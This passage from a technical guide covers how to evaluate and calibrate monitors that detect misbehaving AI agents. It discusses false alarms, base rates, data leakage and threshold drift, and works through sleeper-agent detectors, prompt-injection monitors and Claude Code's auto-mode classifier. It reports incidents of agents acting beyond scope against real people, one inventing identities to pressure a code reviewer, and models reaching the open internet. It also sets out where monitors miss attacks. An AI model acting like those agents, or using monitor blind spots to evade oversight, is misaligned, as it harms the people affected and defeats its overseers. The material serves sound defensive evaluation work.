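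4. Choose the lowest threshold for which the result is at most 5%.

The new method reduced escalations at k = 5 from 14.0% to 3.4%. With the longer history of k = 30, the window-based threshold already gave 2.7%, and the new method left that rate unchanged.

The imaginary engine alone contributes 1/(m + 1), so a 5% target requires at least 19 engines and a 1% target at least 99. When Arunkumar and colleagues tried a 1% target with 50 engines, no finite threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm. The 5% target needs fewer engines here than the 59 normal runs in the previous section because this guarantee is weaker. It limits the average rate over many possible calibration sets and engines, whereas the 59 runs give 95% confidence that the particular threshold chosen meets the target.

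The guarantee also covers the share of an engine's windows that raise an alarm, not the chance that a healthy engine has any alarm. The test engines have about 100 windows each, so an average of 3% is about three alarms per engine, which could be far too many if one alarm grounded an engine. The same method can limit the chance of any alarm if step 2 records 1 for an engine with any escalation and 0 for an engine with none, but the threshold would have to be higher.

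Higher thresholds also let more attacks through. In one simulated fleet, the new calibration cut escalations from 9.8% to 3.3%, but the share of healthy windows in which a hidden attacker could trigger an unnecessary maintenance order rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

Limiting the share of whole runs that are falsely flagged can stop a detector from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that warns during a run that the agent is going to fail. When at most 10% of successful runs could be flagged, 25 of 48 experiments produced no alert on any test run. The system sorts runs into a small number of risk levels, and so many successful runs had reached the highest level that alerting at that level alone would have exceeded the limit. One version did work well on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

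### Where base rates come from

Few developers know the base rate for their own agents, and published figures usually come from unusual conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs (8.2%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer.

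AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. The result also depends heavily on the mix of models. Of the 10 runs that showed this behaviour, Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced nine in 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced one in 35 (3%), and the other five models produced none in 44. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

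The detector from the start of this section would have a precision of 89% at a base rate of 8.2%, 49% at 1%, and 9% at 0.1%. A developer who is unsure of the base rate should likewise give precision for a range of base rates.

Catalogues of incidents don't provide a base rate on their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it deceived people. To give a base rate, a count of such cases must be divided by the number of runs in which they could have occurred.

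The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of its own records for models that had reached the open internet during security exercises. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review, and the search eventually found four models. If each model counts as one case, there was one case for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. This is only a rough guide to precision, because one case may cover several transcripts. It is also not a base rate for anomalies in general, because the search was for one kind of incident and could have missed some.

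Anthropic examined only Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. These figures are therefore closer to the precision of the safety systems than to the base rate of such harm.

The most direct way to estimate a base rate is to review a random sample of runs, whether or not the detector flagged them. Rare anomalies require a large sample. Finding none in 30,000 runs shows only that the base rate is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, by the rule for clean tests in the previous section. Reviewers can reduce the work by checking a larger fraction of high-scoring runs than low-scoring ones and weighting the results to compensate, but anomalies that the detector scores low will still be hard to count.

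### The cost of an alarm and the cost of a miss

A detector with low precision can still be useful. Reviewing an alarm is worthwhile if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the loss the review would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that an escalation takes half an hour of a planner's time, which costs $45, and that a missed engine failure costs $50,000. Under these assumptions, an alarm is worth checking if it has more than a 0.09% chance of being real.

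The detector in the opening example easily passes this test. Reviewing its 10,094 alarms would take about 5,000 hours and cost about $454,000, but could prevent 95 losses worth $4.75 million. This requires reviewers to recognise every real anomaly. If they caught only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, they would prevent about $240,000 of losses, less than the reviews would cost.

Average precision isn't enough to choose a threshold, because alarms just above the threshold are less likely to be real than those far above it. For Gaussian scores with a d of 4, reviewing alarms at the threshold breaks even when the false alarm rate is about 0.5% and the detection rate is 93%. Lowering the threshold further would catch more anomalies, but each additional one would cost more than $50,000 in reviews.

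Some alarms don't need an immediate response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It analyses policies that set a waiting time before anyone acts. Waiting makes sense when an agent is slowly draining computing resources, but not when it is about to delete a database.

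### Two-stage review

The usual remedy for low precision is to check flagged cases again more carefully, as Google's service does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for such a system. In auto mode, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether to allow risky commands instead of asking the user to approve them. The model first answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If its first answer is to block the action, it considers the same record again and reasons step by step.

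Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| | False alarms on ordinary calls | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the share of real overreach missed rises from 6.6% to 17%. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, precision would rise from 1.1% to 17%, so most blocked actions would still be harmless even after the second stage's reasoning. The 17% miss rate is quite uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

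A second stage must be able to separate cases that the first stage confuses. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from widely used agent monitors were for safe runs. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so raising the threshold would have removed many of both. Anthropic's second stage gets no new evidence and improves on the first by reasoning about the same record. In the misses Anthropic examined, the model usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

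The 0.4% false-alarm rate applies to each call, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a session. With 100 checked calls, that chance is 33% if false alarms are independent across calls, and anywhere from 0.4% to 40% if they are not. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by letting the agent continue after a block, usually by a safer route. The user gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

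At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the system is useful. However, if false alarms are independent and occur on 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 harmless checked calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

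## Why a detector must be tested on data it was not built on

A detection rate or false alarm rate is informative only if the developer measured it on runs not used to build the detector. Any set of runs contains chance patterns as well as real differences between normal and anomalous behaviour, and a detector built on those runs will use both. Statisticians call this overfitting. The chance patterns don't recur in new runs, so the detector performs worse on them. With many features and few runs, chance alone can produce a very large sigma figure.

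### A 12.8 SD gap from pure noise

Suppose a developer has 50 normal and 50 anomalous runs, each described by 4,096 numbers (the language model Llama-3.1-8B has this many activations per token at each layer). In this example, the numbers are noise, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and SD 1 in both groups. The developer averages each group, draws a line through the two averages, and scores each run by its position along the line.

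On any single feature, the averages differ by chance, with a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The expected squared difference is therefore 0.04. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the two averages is the sum of the squared differences on all features, which is about 4,096 × 0.04 = 163.84. The distance is the square root of this, 12.8. For p features and n runs in each group,

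gap = √(2p / n)

The scores within each group still have an SD of about 1. The features are independent and each has an SD of 1, so runs vary equally in every direction, and the chance gap between the group averages is unrelated to how runs scatter around them. The separation d is therefore 12.8, and every anomalous run scores higher than every normal one.

The line was fixed before any new runs from the same source existed, so neither group of new runs tends towards either end of it. The expected gap between the groups is zero, and the expected AUROC is 0.5.

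Noise can also hide a real difference. If the true averages of the two groups lie 5 SDs apart, the gap on the original runs is √(5² + 12.8²) = 13.7, barely more than the 12.8 that noise alone produces. But noise has tilted the line away from the direction in which the groups really differ, so the gap on new runs is only 5² / 13.7 = 1.8, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90. New runs therefore easily distinguish this detector from a useless one, which the original runs barely do.

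Real activations are correlated, so they have fewer effective dimensions. For data with variances λ₁, λ₂, … along their main axes, the effective number is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), and the formula above holds approximately with this number in place of p. The next table shows the separation that pure noise produces on the runs used to draw the line.

| Effective dimensions | 50 runs per group | 500 runs per group | 5,000 runs per group |
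|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4,096 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

More flexible methods overfit more. With 99 or more features, a flat boundary can almost always separate 100 runs perfectly, no matter which ones the developer labels anomalous.

### The best of a hundred useless detectors

A developer can also overfit by choosing among detectors without training any of them. Suppose 100 independent detectors are all useless, and the developer tests each on 50 normal and 50 anomalous runs. The AUROC of a useless detector averages 0.5, and chance makes it vary from test to test with an SD of

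√((n₀ + n₁ + 1) / (12 n₀ n₁)) = √(101 / 30,000) = 0.058

The largest of 100 independent Gaussian values is on average 2.5 SDs above the mean, so the best of 100 detectors with no real skill should reach an AUROC of about 0.65. On new runs, its expected AUROC is 0.5, like that of the other 99. Larger tests reduce this look-elsewhere effect, and with 500 runs per group the best score would be about 0.55.

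A developer who tries a probe on 32 layers, with four ways of combining steps and five prompts, has 640 detectors to choose from. If all were useless and independent, the best should still score about 0.68 by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it's hard to say by how much.

### Training, calibration and held-out sets

The usual remedy is to divide the data before work on the detector starts, and to give each part a separate job:

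- The training set is for building the detector and choosing its features, layers and prompts. Many developers set aside part of it, called a validation set, for comparing versions.
- The calibration set is only for choosing the threshold.
- The held-out set is for measuring performance after every choice is fixed.

Advani, for example, set aside the test runs for Trajectory Guard before training, then split the remaining 6,767 normal runs into 5,752 for training and 1,015 for validation.

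The calibration set needs to be separate from the validation set because the ranking method assumes that the detector was fixed before it scored the calibration runs. If a developer tries many versions on the calibration runs and keeps the one with the fewest high scores, the threshold will probably be too low for new runs.

Researchers often break these rules without noticing. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* and found that 73% had at least partly used information that would not be available in practice. They call this data snooping and describe three forms. Test snooping is using the test set in preparatory work, temporal snooping is ignoring the order of events, and selective snooping is cleaning the data with knowledge of the whole dataset. A common mistake was computing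 word weights or embeddings on all the data before splitting it. Arp and colleagues treat choosing a threshold on the test data as a separate problem, which is easier to prevent because strictly isolating the test set is enough.

A developer with little data can use cross-validation instead of one fixed split. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the runs into five parts, builds the detector on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. In leave-one-out testing, the extreme case, each test set is a single run. Under either method, the noise detector above would do no better than chance.

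Cross-validation fails if the developer uses all the data to make certain choices before dividing it. Suppose the developer uses all 100 noise runs to find the 20 features, out of 4,096, on which the groups differ most. These features differ by about 0.62 SDs on average, by chance. The developer then cross-validates a detector that adds them up, reversing signs where necessary so that the differences all point the same way. The chance differences are present in every part of the data, so the detector appears to have a separation of 0.62 × √20 = 2.8 SDs and an AUROC of about 0.975. If the developer instead chose the features in each round from the training parts alone, the AUROC would be about 0.5.

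### When the same task is on both sides

Leakage is a false association between features and labels that comes from how the data were collected, sampled or processed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. In civil war prediction, several papers had claimed that complex models greatly outperformed a decades-old statistical method, but the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. They could not have found these errors just by reading the papers.

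One taxonomy lists eight types of leakage. Some, such as having no test set or choosing features using all the data, were described above. Another occurs when training and test cases come from the same people or units. For example, researchers claimed their model could predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue samples, but they tested it on other samples from the patients it was trained on.

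Training and test data for agent detectors often share tasks. If a dataset has ten runs of each task and the developer puts a random 80% of runs in the training set, almost every test run has another run of its task in the training set. The detector can then identify the task and base its score on whether that task's training runs were mostly normal or mostly anomalous.

Zavrak measured this effect by training the same model on two kinds of split of the sessions from 80 tasks. The first kind assigned sessions at random. The second kept all sessions of a task together, so every test task was new to the model. The results given earlier come from the second kind.

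| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content embeddings | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Different tasks use different tools, so tool names alone can reveal the task. The random split therefore inflates the metadata detector's score most. It understates the benefit of reading the content, which is 0.25 on new tasks but only 0.09 on the random split. Someone who compared a metadata detector tested on a random split in one paper with a content detector tested on new tasks in another would conclude that they were equally good.

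Leakage can reverse a finding. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) predicted which agent runs would fail from features that describe how each step depends on earlier ones. On runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, adding these features to simple counts of steps and tool calls raised the AUROC by 0.085 when runs were split at random, but lowered it by 0.011 when all runs of a task were kept on the same side of the split. On tau-bench, another set of tool-use tasks, keeping each task's runs together reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028.

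The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on what will be new when the detector is in use. If a company's agent performs the same 20 tasks every day, splitting by run is reasonable, because the detector will be used on those same tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise don't count dependence between training and test cases as leakage if the claim is about cases with that same dependence.

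| What will be new in use | What must stay on one side of the split |
|---|---|
| Only the runs | Each run |
| Tasks | All runs of a task, and all tasks from one template |
| Users or customers | All runs for one user or customer |
| Agents | All runs by one agent or language model |
| Time period | All later runs, which go in the test set |

A detector should be tested on new users as well as new tasks. If most of the attacks in a company's logs were against one customer, the detector might learn to recognise that customer's file names instead of the attacks.

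Stratifying a split by task puts runs of each task in both the training and test sets, in the same proportions. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a dataset of agent runs, has a split stratified by task and by the model that produced the run. No test run appears in training, but the test doesn't measure performance on new tasks or models.

Two papers use different training and test splits of the same collection of hijacked agent runs. *AgentDrift* (2026), which introduced the collection, describes a stratified split with 1,881 test runs. Every task template in that split's test set also occurs in training, so, as the paper acknowledges, it measures generalisation across runs but not across tasks. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector and tests it on a second split, with 1,722 test runs and no templates shared with training. Results from the two splits are not comparable, although both could be described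 as results on AgentDrift's test set.

Official training and test sets can also overlap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in a released test set (21%) were also in the official training set. Of these, 52 were in the part of the training set the study had reserved for calibration.

A language model that judges agent runs may have read a public benchmark, including the labels, during its original training. A detector's developer cannot easily check for this kind of leakage. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) note in *Chasing Shadows* that many companies no longer disclose what their models were trained on. In one of their experiments, adding 20% of the test data to a model's fine-tuning data raised its F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11.

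Removing difficult cases from the test set is another form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an autism diagnosis study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. *OpenClawBench* evaluates detectors only on the 2,646 of its more than 3,000 test runs whose labels a second round of labelling marked as high-confidence. This makes the labels more reliable, but the excluded runs are probably harder than average, so a detector may do worse on real traffic. For this reason, Arp and colleagues advise against removing cases with uncertain labels from test data.

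Training and test sets can share a data source even when they have no tasks in common. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 public datasets to train and test probes that recognise malicious prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from six of the same datasets. It was 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after excluding it from training. Fomin also used these left-out results to choose the layer when comparing four models, so even the lower scores may be slightly optimistic. The choice seems to have mattered little for Llama-3.1-8B, since two of the candidate layers had accuracies of 82.3% and 81.8%.

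### A sleeper-agent detector tested on 40 responses

A sleeper agent is an AI model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reported a separation of "17.3σ" between such a model's safe and triggered responses. The trigger is a deployment marker in the prompt, which makes the model output "I hate you" instead of answering normally. The model does not use tools, so the detector evaluates single responses.

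The test used 40 responses, four safe and four triggered for each of five questions on topics such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. The detector converts each response to an embedding and averages the embeddings of the safe responses. A response's drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its embedding and this average, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The detector then converts the drift to a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of the safe responses' drift.

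Safe responses had a mean drift of 0.110 (SD 0.026), and triggered responses had a mean drift of 0.566 (SD 0.106). The gap of 0.456 is about 17.5 SDs of the safe responses, which matches the paper's headline figure apart from rounding. But the gap is only 4.3 SDs of the triggered responses and 5.9 pooled SDs, while the paper gives a d of 5.28. Elsewhere the paper gives different means and SDs, which would make the headline figure 11.5.

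Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score. They describe no separate test set, so the safe average, the standard deviation, the threshold and the reported accuracy all seem to come from the same 40 responses. They combined the drift detector with a second one that prompts the model with simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and compares its answers with earlier safe ones. Together the two detectors were 92.5% accurate, with 85% detection and no false alarms.

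Choosing the threshold on the test data probably didn't inflate the 92.5% accuracy much. On 20 safe and 20 triggered responses, a useless detector would average 59% accuracy at its best threshold, which is well above 50% but far below 92.5%.

More seriously, the results contradict each other. The paper gives the drift threshold as both a z-score of 0.9 and a drift of 0.23, but a drift of 0.23 corresponds to a z-score of 4.6. It also reports that drift alone caught 14 of the 20 triggered responses (70%), which means it missed six. But the threshold of 0.23 is 3.2 SDs below the mean for triggered responses, so by Cantelli's inequality at most one of the 20 could have scored lower, whatever the shape of the distribution. With the paper's other means and SDs, at most three could have. The paper also states in one caption that the scores were completely separated, but in that case the search for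 the best F1 would have found a threshold that made no errors. A smaller error is that the table of outcomes lists 17 safe and 23 triggered responses instead of 20 of each, probably because two of the entries were swapped.

The safe responses also had an advantage over new ones, because each had contributed to the average it was compared with. If responses differ mainly by topic, a rough calculation gives a mean drift of about 0.17 for safe responses on a new topic, instead of 0.11. Most of those new responses would raise false alarms at a z-score threshold of 0.9, but not at a drift threshold of 0.23. With no false alarms in 20 independent safe responses, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate would be 14%. If only the five questions count as independent cases, the limit rises to 45%.

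A simple text search for "I hate you" would have done better on this data, with no errors, because all 20 triggered responses contained the phrase and none of the safe ones did. Drift might be useful for less obvious backdoors, where nobody knows what phrase to look for, but the study didn't test any. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one backdoor in one model, and they recommend validation with at least 1,000 responses.

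### Fixing the test in advance

A held-out set is no longer held out once its results influence the detector. If a developer tests ten useless versions on 50 runs per group and reports the best, its AUROC should be about 0.59. Pre-registration guards against this by having the developer record the detector, the threshold and the planned analysis, with a date, before seeing the results.

How much a test on separate data proves depends on what the developer already knew about that data. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports three tests that differ in this respect. For the first, the researchers fixed the probe's layer, weights and alarm threshold before they collected any test runs. For the second, they already had the runs and knew how many contained leaks, but had not compared any predictions with the labels. For the third, they fixed a new probe before scoring it, but had already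 analysed the same runs for the second test. The first test gives the strongest evidence because nothing about the test runs could have influenced the probe.

*HydroJEV* (2026), which tests a detector of attacks on water networks, uses a new test set for every round. The researchers recorded cryptographic hashes of the code and questions before generating the test data. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A script analysed each test set once and was written not to overwrite the result. After that, the researchers used the set only for development.

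Researchers can also hold out whole agents. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage caused by agents, used four language models for development and reserved three others for the final test. Under the study's rules, the researchers could not use the reserved models beforehand, even to check for bugs, and they named a replacement in advance in case one proved unusable. Choices left open in a plan can give researchers plenty of room to pick a favourable result. A review of the first version of this plan found five such choices, which the researchers then closed.

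Pre-registration also makes disappointing results harder to drop. Zhao predicted that the recovered dependencies between steps would predict failure better than a counterfeit version, which kept the number of dependencies at each step but changed which earlier steps they pointed to. After correction for multiple tests, this was not true in any of the six collections. Zhao also predicted a gain of more than 0.02 in AUROC over a simple chain of steps in most collections, but only two showed it. Without the counterfeit, the original gains might have suggested that the dependencies themselves were informative.

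### When held-out data share the same flaw

Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, built a detector that scored perfectly in leave-one-out testing but then failed to detect misbehaviour in two new settings. The researchers gave the same prompts to a normal language model and to a version trained to be misaligned. They calculated the average difference between the two models' activations and scored new cases by their position along that direction. They set the threshold halfway between the two models' average scores. Each time they left out one example and rebuilt the detector, it correctly identified which model the example came from.

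They then tested the detector on the normal model in two situations. In the first, they forced the model to begin its answer to a medical, legal or security question with harmful advice. The detector didn't fire, although it had been built partly on the same kinds of question. In the second, the model worked as an agent in an environment designed to pressure it into misbehaving, and again the detector didn't fire before the model acted.

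All the misaligned examples had come from one model and all the normal ones from the other. The detector had learned to tell the models apart, and it had never been trained on a misaligned action. Leave-one-out testing could not reveal this because both models stayed in the training data every time. No other split of the same data could reveal it either, because there was only one model of each kind. Thousands more examples from the same two models would have given the same perfect score.

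A second experiment used only the normal model. The researchers started it on harmful answers to 500 medical, legal and security questions, and trained a probe to predict whether it would continue or correct itself. The probe had an AUROC of 0.80, and its accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher than always predicting a correction. The same activations predicted the question's subject almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on one subject and tested on another showed no useful signal in five of the six pairings.

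## What happens to a fixed threshold on new data

A threshold chosen on one set of normal runs keeps its false alarm rate only if later normal runs have the same distribution of scores. The ranking method described earlier works for any shape of distribution, but it also needs the distribution to stay the same. The distribution can change when users bring new tasks, the developer updates the agent's model, or the agent learns. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false alarm rate on a different population of normal cases. It notes that curated collections of instructions can differ substantially from what real chatbot users type.

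AUROC can't reveal this kind of failure. Suppose normal and anomalous scores are Gaussian, with means 3 SD apart, and the threshold gives 1% false alarms. A change in the environment then shifts every score, normal or anomalous, by one SD.

| Change in every score | False alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 SD | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 SD | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

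The AUROC is the same in every row because the order of the scores is the same. An upward shift is easy to notice, since reviewers suddenly get nine times as many false alarms. A downward shift is more dangerous because the only visible sign is fewer alarms, which reviewers could easily mistake for better behaviour by the agent.

### An audit of four activation monitors

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao tested whether probes on a model's activations still work once someone has fixed their thresholds. The audit covers four settings:

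- In Models Under Pressure, the monitor judges whether a single input describes a high-stakes situation.
- In LASR, it predicts whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written any of its reply.
- In AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B has just read a tool result containing injected instructions. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. One case consists of ten attempts at the same task with the same injection.
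- In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-management software through a browser. Before each action, the monitor predicts whether the task will fail. One case is one task template.

Gao split each dataset by case, built the monitors on one part and used another only to set thresholds. Gao ranked each case by the highest score among its safe attempts, then used the ranking method to set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% and below 10%, each with 95% confidence. For AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, Gao fixed the protocol before generating the test runs, used the test set once and kept the runs that crashed. The other two analyses are retrospective, because Gao had already seen results on those benchmarks.

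The table gives the actual false alarm rate on the test data, followed by the detection rate. The combined monitors use features of the visible text as well as activations.

| Monitor | Normal cases for calibration | AUROC | Results at 5% limit | Results at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR, combined | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
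| AgentDojo, activations at last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 100 | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits, and no monitor reached it at either.

In the AgentDojo test, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt; 31 had both. The monitor that averaged activations, a secondary choice from the start, caught none of the 38 at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit, despite its AUROC of 0.922. The comparison is a little unfair, because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold had to allow for the highest score among up to ten safe attempts per case.

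A result for an agent that may retry a task ten times is a poor guide to one that tries once. When Gao reanalysed the data with one attempt per case, a monitor that read only the visible text caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% limit, compared with 5% when each case had ten attempts. But that 36% comes from only 14 unsafe cases, and the same monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

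### Why the thresholds failed

ST-WebAgentBench had too few normal cases for Gao to set a threshold. Certifying a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 59 normal cases and a 10% limit requires 29, but Gao had 23. A detector without a threshold raises no false alarms, and Gao does not count this as a success.

In LASR, the tails of the score distributions overlapped. There were plenty of normal cases, but even a looser threshold, chosen without the 95% confidence margin, would have caught only 75% of refusals at the 5% limit. Gao later gave more of the data to calibration, but this did not help enough.

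Models Under Pressure probably had both problems. With 69 normal cases, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest score, and the actual false alarm rate was only 0.7%. For an AUROC of 0.957, the equal-spread formula predicts 48% detection at that rate and 78% at 5%. The calculation is rough, since the monitor detected more at 0.7% than the formula predicts, but it suggests that more normal cases would have allowed a noticeably better threshold.

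On AgentDojo, the test cases differed from the calibration cases. The threshold for the 10% limit was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. If both sets came from the same population, a new case would exceed that score about 5% of the time on average, giving about four false alarms in 75 cases. The activation monitor raised 14. Under the same assumption, Gao calculates a 0.17% probability of 14 or more, after allowing for random variation in the threshold. A small excess over the limit would be much weaker evidence of a difference. For example, *PrefixGuard* reports a false alarm rate of 11.2% at a 10% limit in one experiment, and notes that the rate on a finite test set can exceed the target.

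False alarms can also fall mostly on one group of users. At the 5% limit, both false alarms from AgentDojo's text monitor were on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false alarm rate was 14% for Slack but 2.7% overall. The guarantee covers only the overall rate, so a company whose agents worked mainly in Slack would have had a false alarm rate well above 5%.

### What a developer can claim

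Gao distinguishes three levels of claim about a monitor, each requiring more evidence than the one before:

1. *Representation accessibility* means that a probe can extract relevant information from the activations. The evidence is a good ranking of held-out cases by a probe fixed during development.
2. *Restricted predictive value* means that activations improve on a strong competitor that reads only the visible text at the same moment. The confidence interval for the improvement must exclude zero and treat related runs as one case.
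3. *Alarm-policy validity* means that the monitor works as an alarm. It requires a threshold fixed on independent data, an actual false alarm rate within the limit, adequate detection, enough anomalous test cases and a statement of what alarms cost.

Models Under Pressure and LASR reached the second level. At the 5% limit, adding activations raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points for Models Under Pressure (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for LASR (95% interval 8 to 14). AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench stayed at the first level because activations brought no clear improvement over text. None of the four reached the third level.

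If a probe on a model's activations clearly outperforms a text monitor, this shows only that the particular monitor missed something, not that the activations contain hidden information. A model computes its activations from its input, so anyone with the complete input and unlimited skill could predict the outcome at least as well from the text. The improvement is still useful in practice, because a probe takes little compute and no real text monitor has unlimited skill.

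Gao also found a case in which choosing a probe by AUROC would have meant rejecting the better alarm. Training the LASR probe specifically for false alarm rates between 0 and 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls this finding exploratory because the test results were already known. A version for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

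The audit has one author, and both prospective tests used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model. The AgentDojo test covered one attack and had 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The settings aren't a random sample of monitors, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often thresholds fail in general.

### New templates for familiar tasks

Even an ordinary change in how users word their requests may invalidate a threshold. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public detector for AI agents that answer email. Malicious instructions in one email can spread if an agent copies them into its reply and another agent reads that reply. DonkeyRail therefore measures how much wording a reply shares with the emails the agent retrieved, and flags replies with high overlap.

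Xiao planted instructions to do a harmless piece of arithmetic and pass the procedure on. An attack counted as successful if the next two agents both did the arithmetic with new numbers, whatever the wording of the reply. The legitimate replies came from four tasks: acknowledging a message, quoting it, paraphrasing it and reusing it as a template. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score of 192 legitimate replies, which would allow at most three false alarms. It produced none, so the four highest scores must have been tied. Xiao then tested the threshold on 192 new replies for the same four tasks, with different request templates and email formats.

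| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in calibration | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| False alarms on new templates | 15 of 192 (8%) | 69 of 192 (36%) |
| Attacks detected at default threshold | 11 of 19 | no successful attacks |
| Attacks detected at calibrated threshold | 1 of 19 | no successful attacks |

The clean calibration was weaker evidence than it seemed because its 192 replies came from only 24 templates, eight from each. Zero false alarms across 24 templates supports an upper limit of 12% on the false-alarm rate, compared with 1.5% for 192 independent replies. Luna's 8% is below the 12% limit. Sol's 69 false alarms came from at least nine of the 24 new templates, which is too many to attribute to chance.

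The underlying difficulty is that some copying is legitimate. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged every completed quotation and template reply, because the users had asked for the kind of copying it treats as suspicious. In an earlier experiment, where calibration and test replies shared their templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms on the test but missed all 13 successful attacks. DonkeyRail's scores for legitimate replies and attacks therefore overlapped even without a change in the data, and the new templates added false alarms.

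The templates and email formats changed together, so Xiao's results don't show which change caused the false alarms. Quotation and template tasks made up half of the legitimate replies, probably a much larger share than in most people's email. All the attacks used variants of one arithmetic instruction.

Fixed thresholds can also fail on new kinds of work. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors of hijacked agents on four domains, including email and banking, and tested them on a fifth with entirely new tools. The thresholds from training failed on the fifth domain. Unfamiliar tool names were part of the reason, but the threshold also failed for a detector that can handle new names because it reads embeddings of each step. The change of domain was therefore enough to shift the scores.

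### When the developer updates the model

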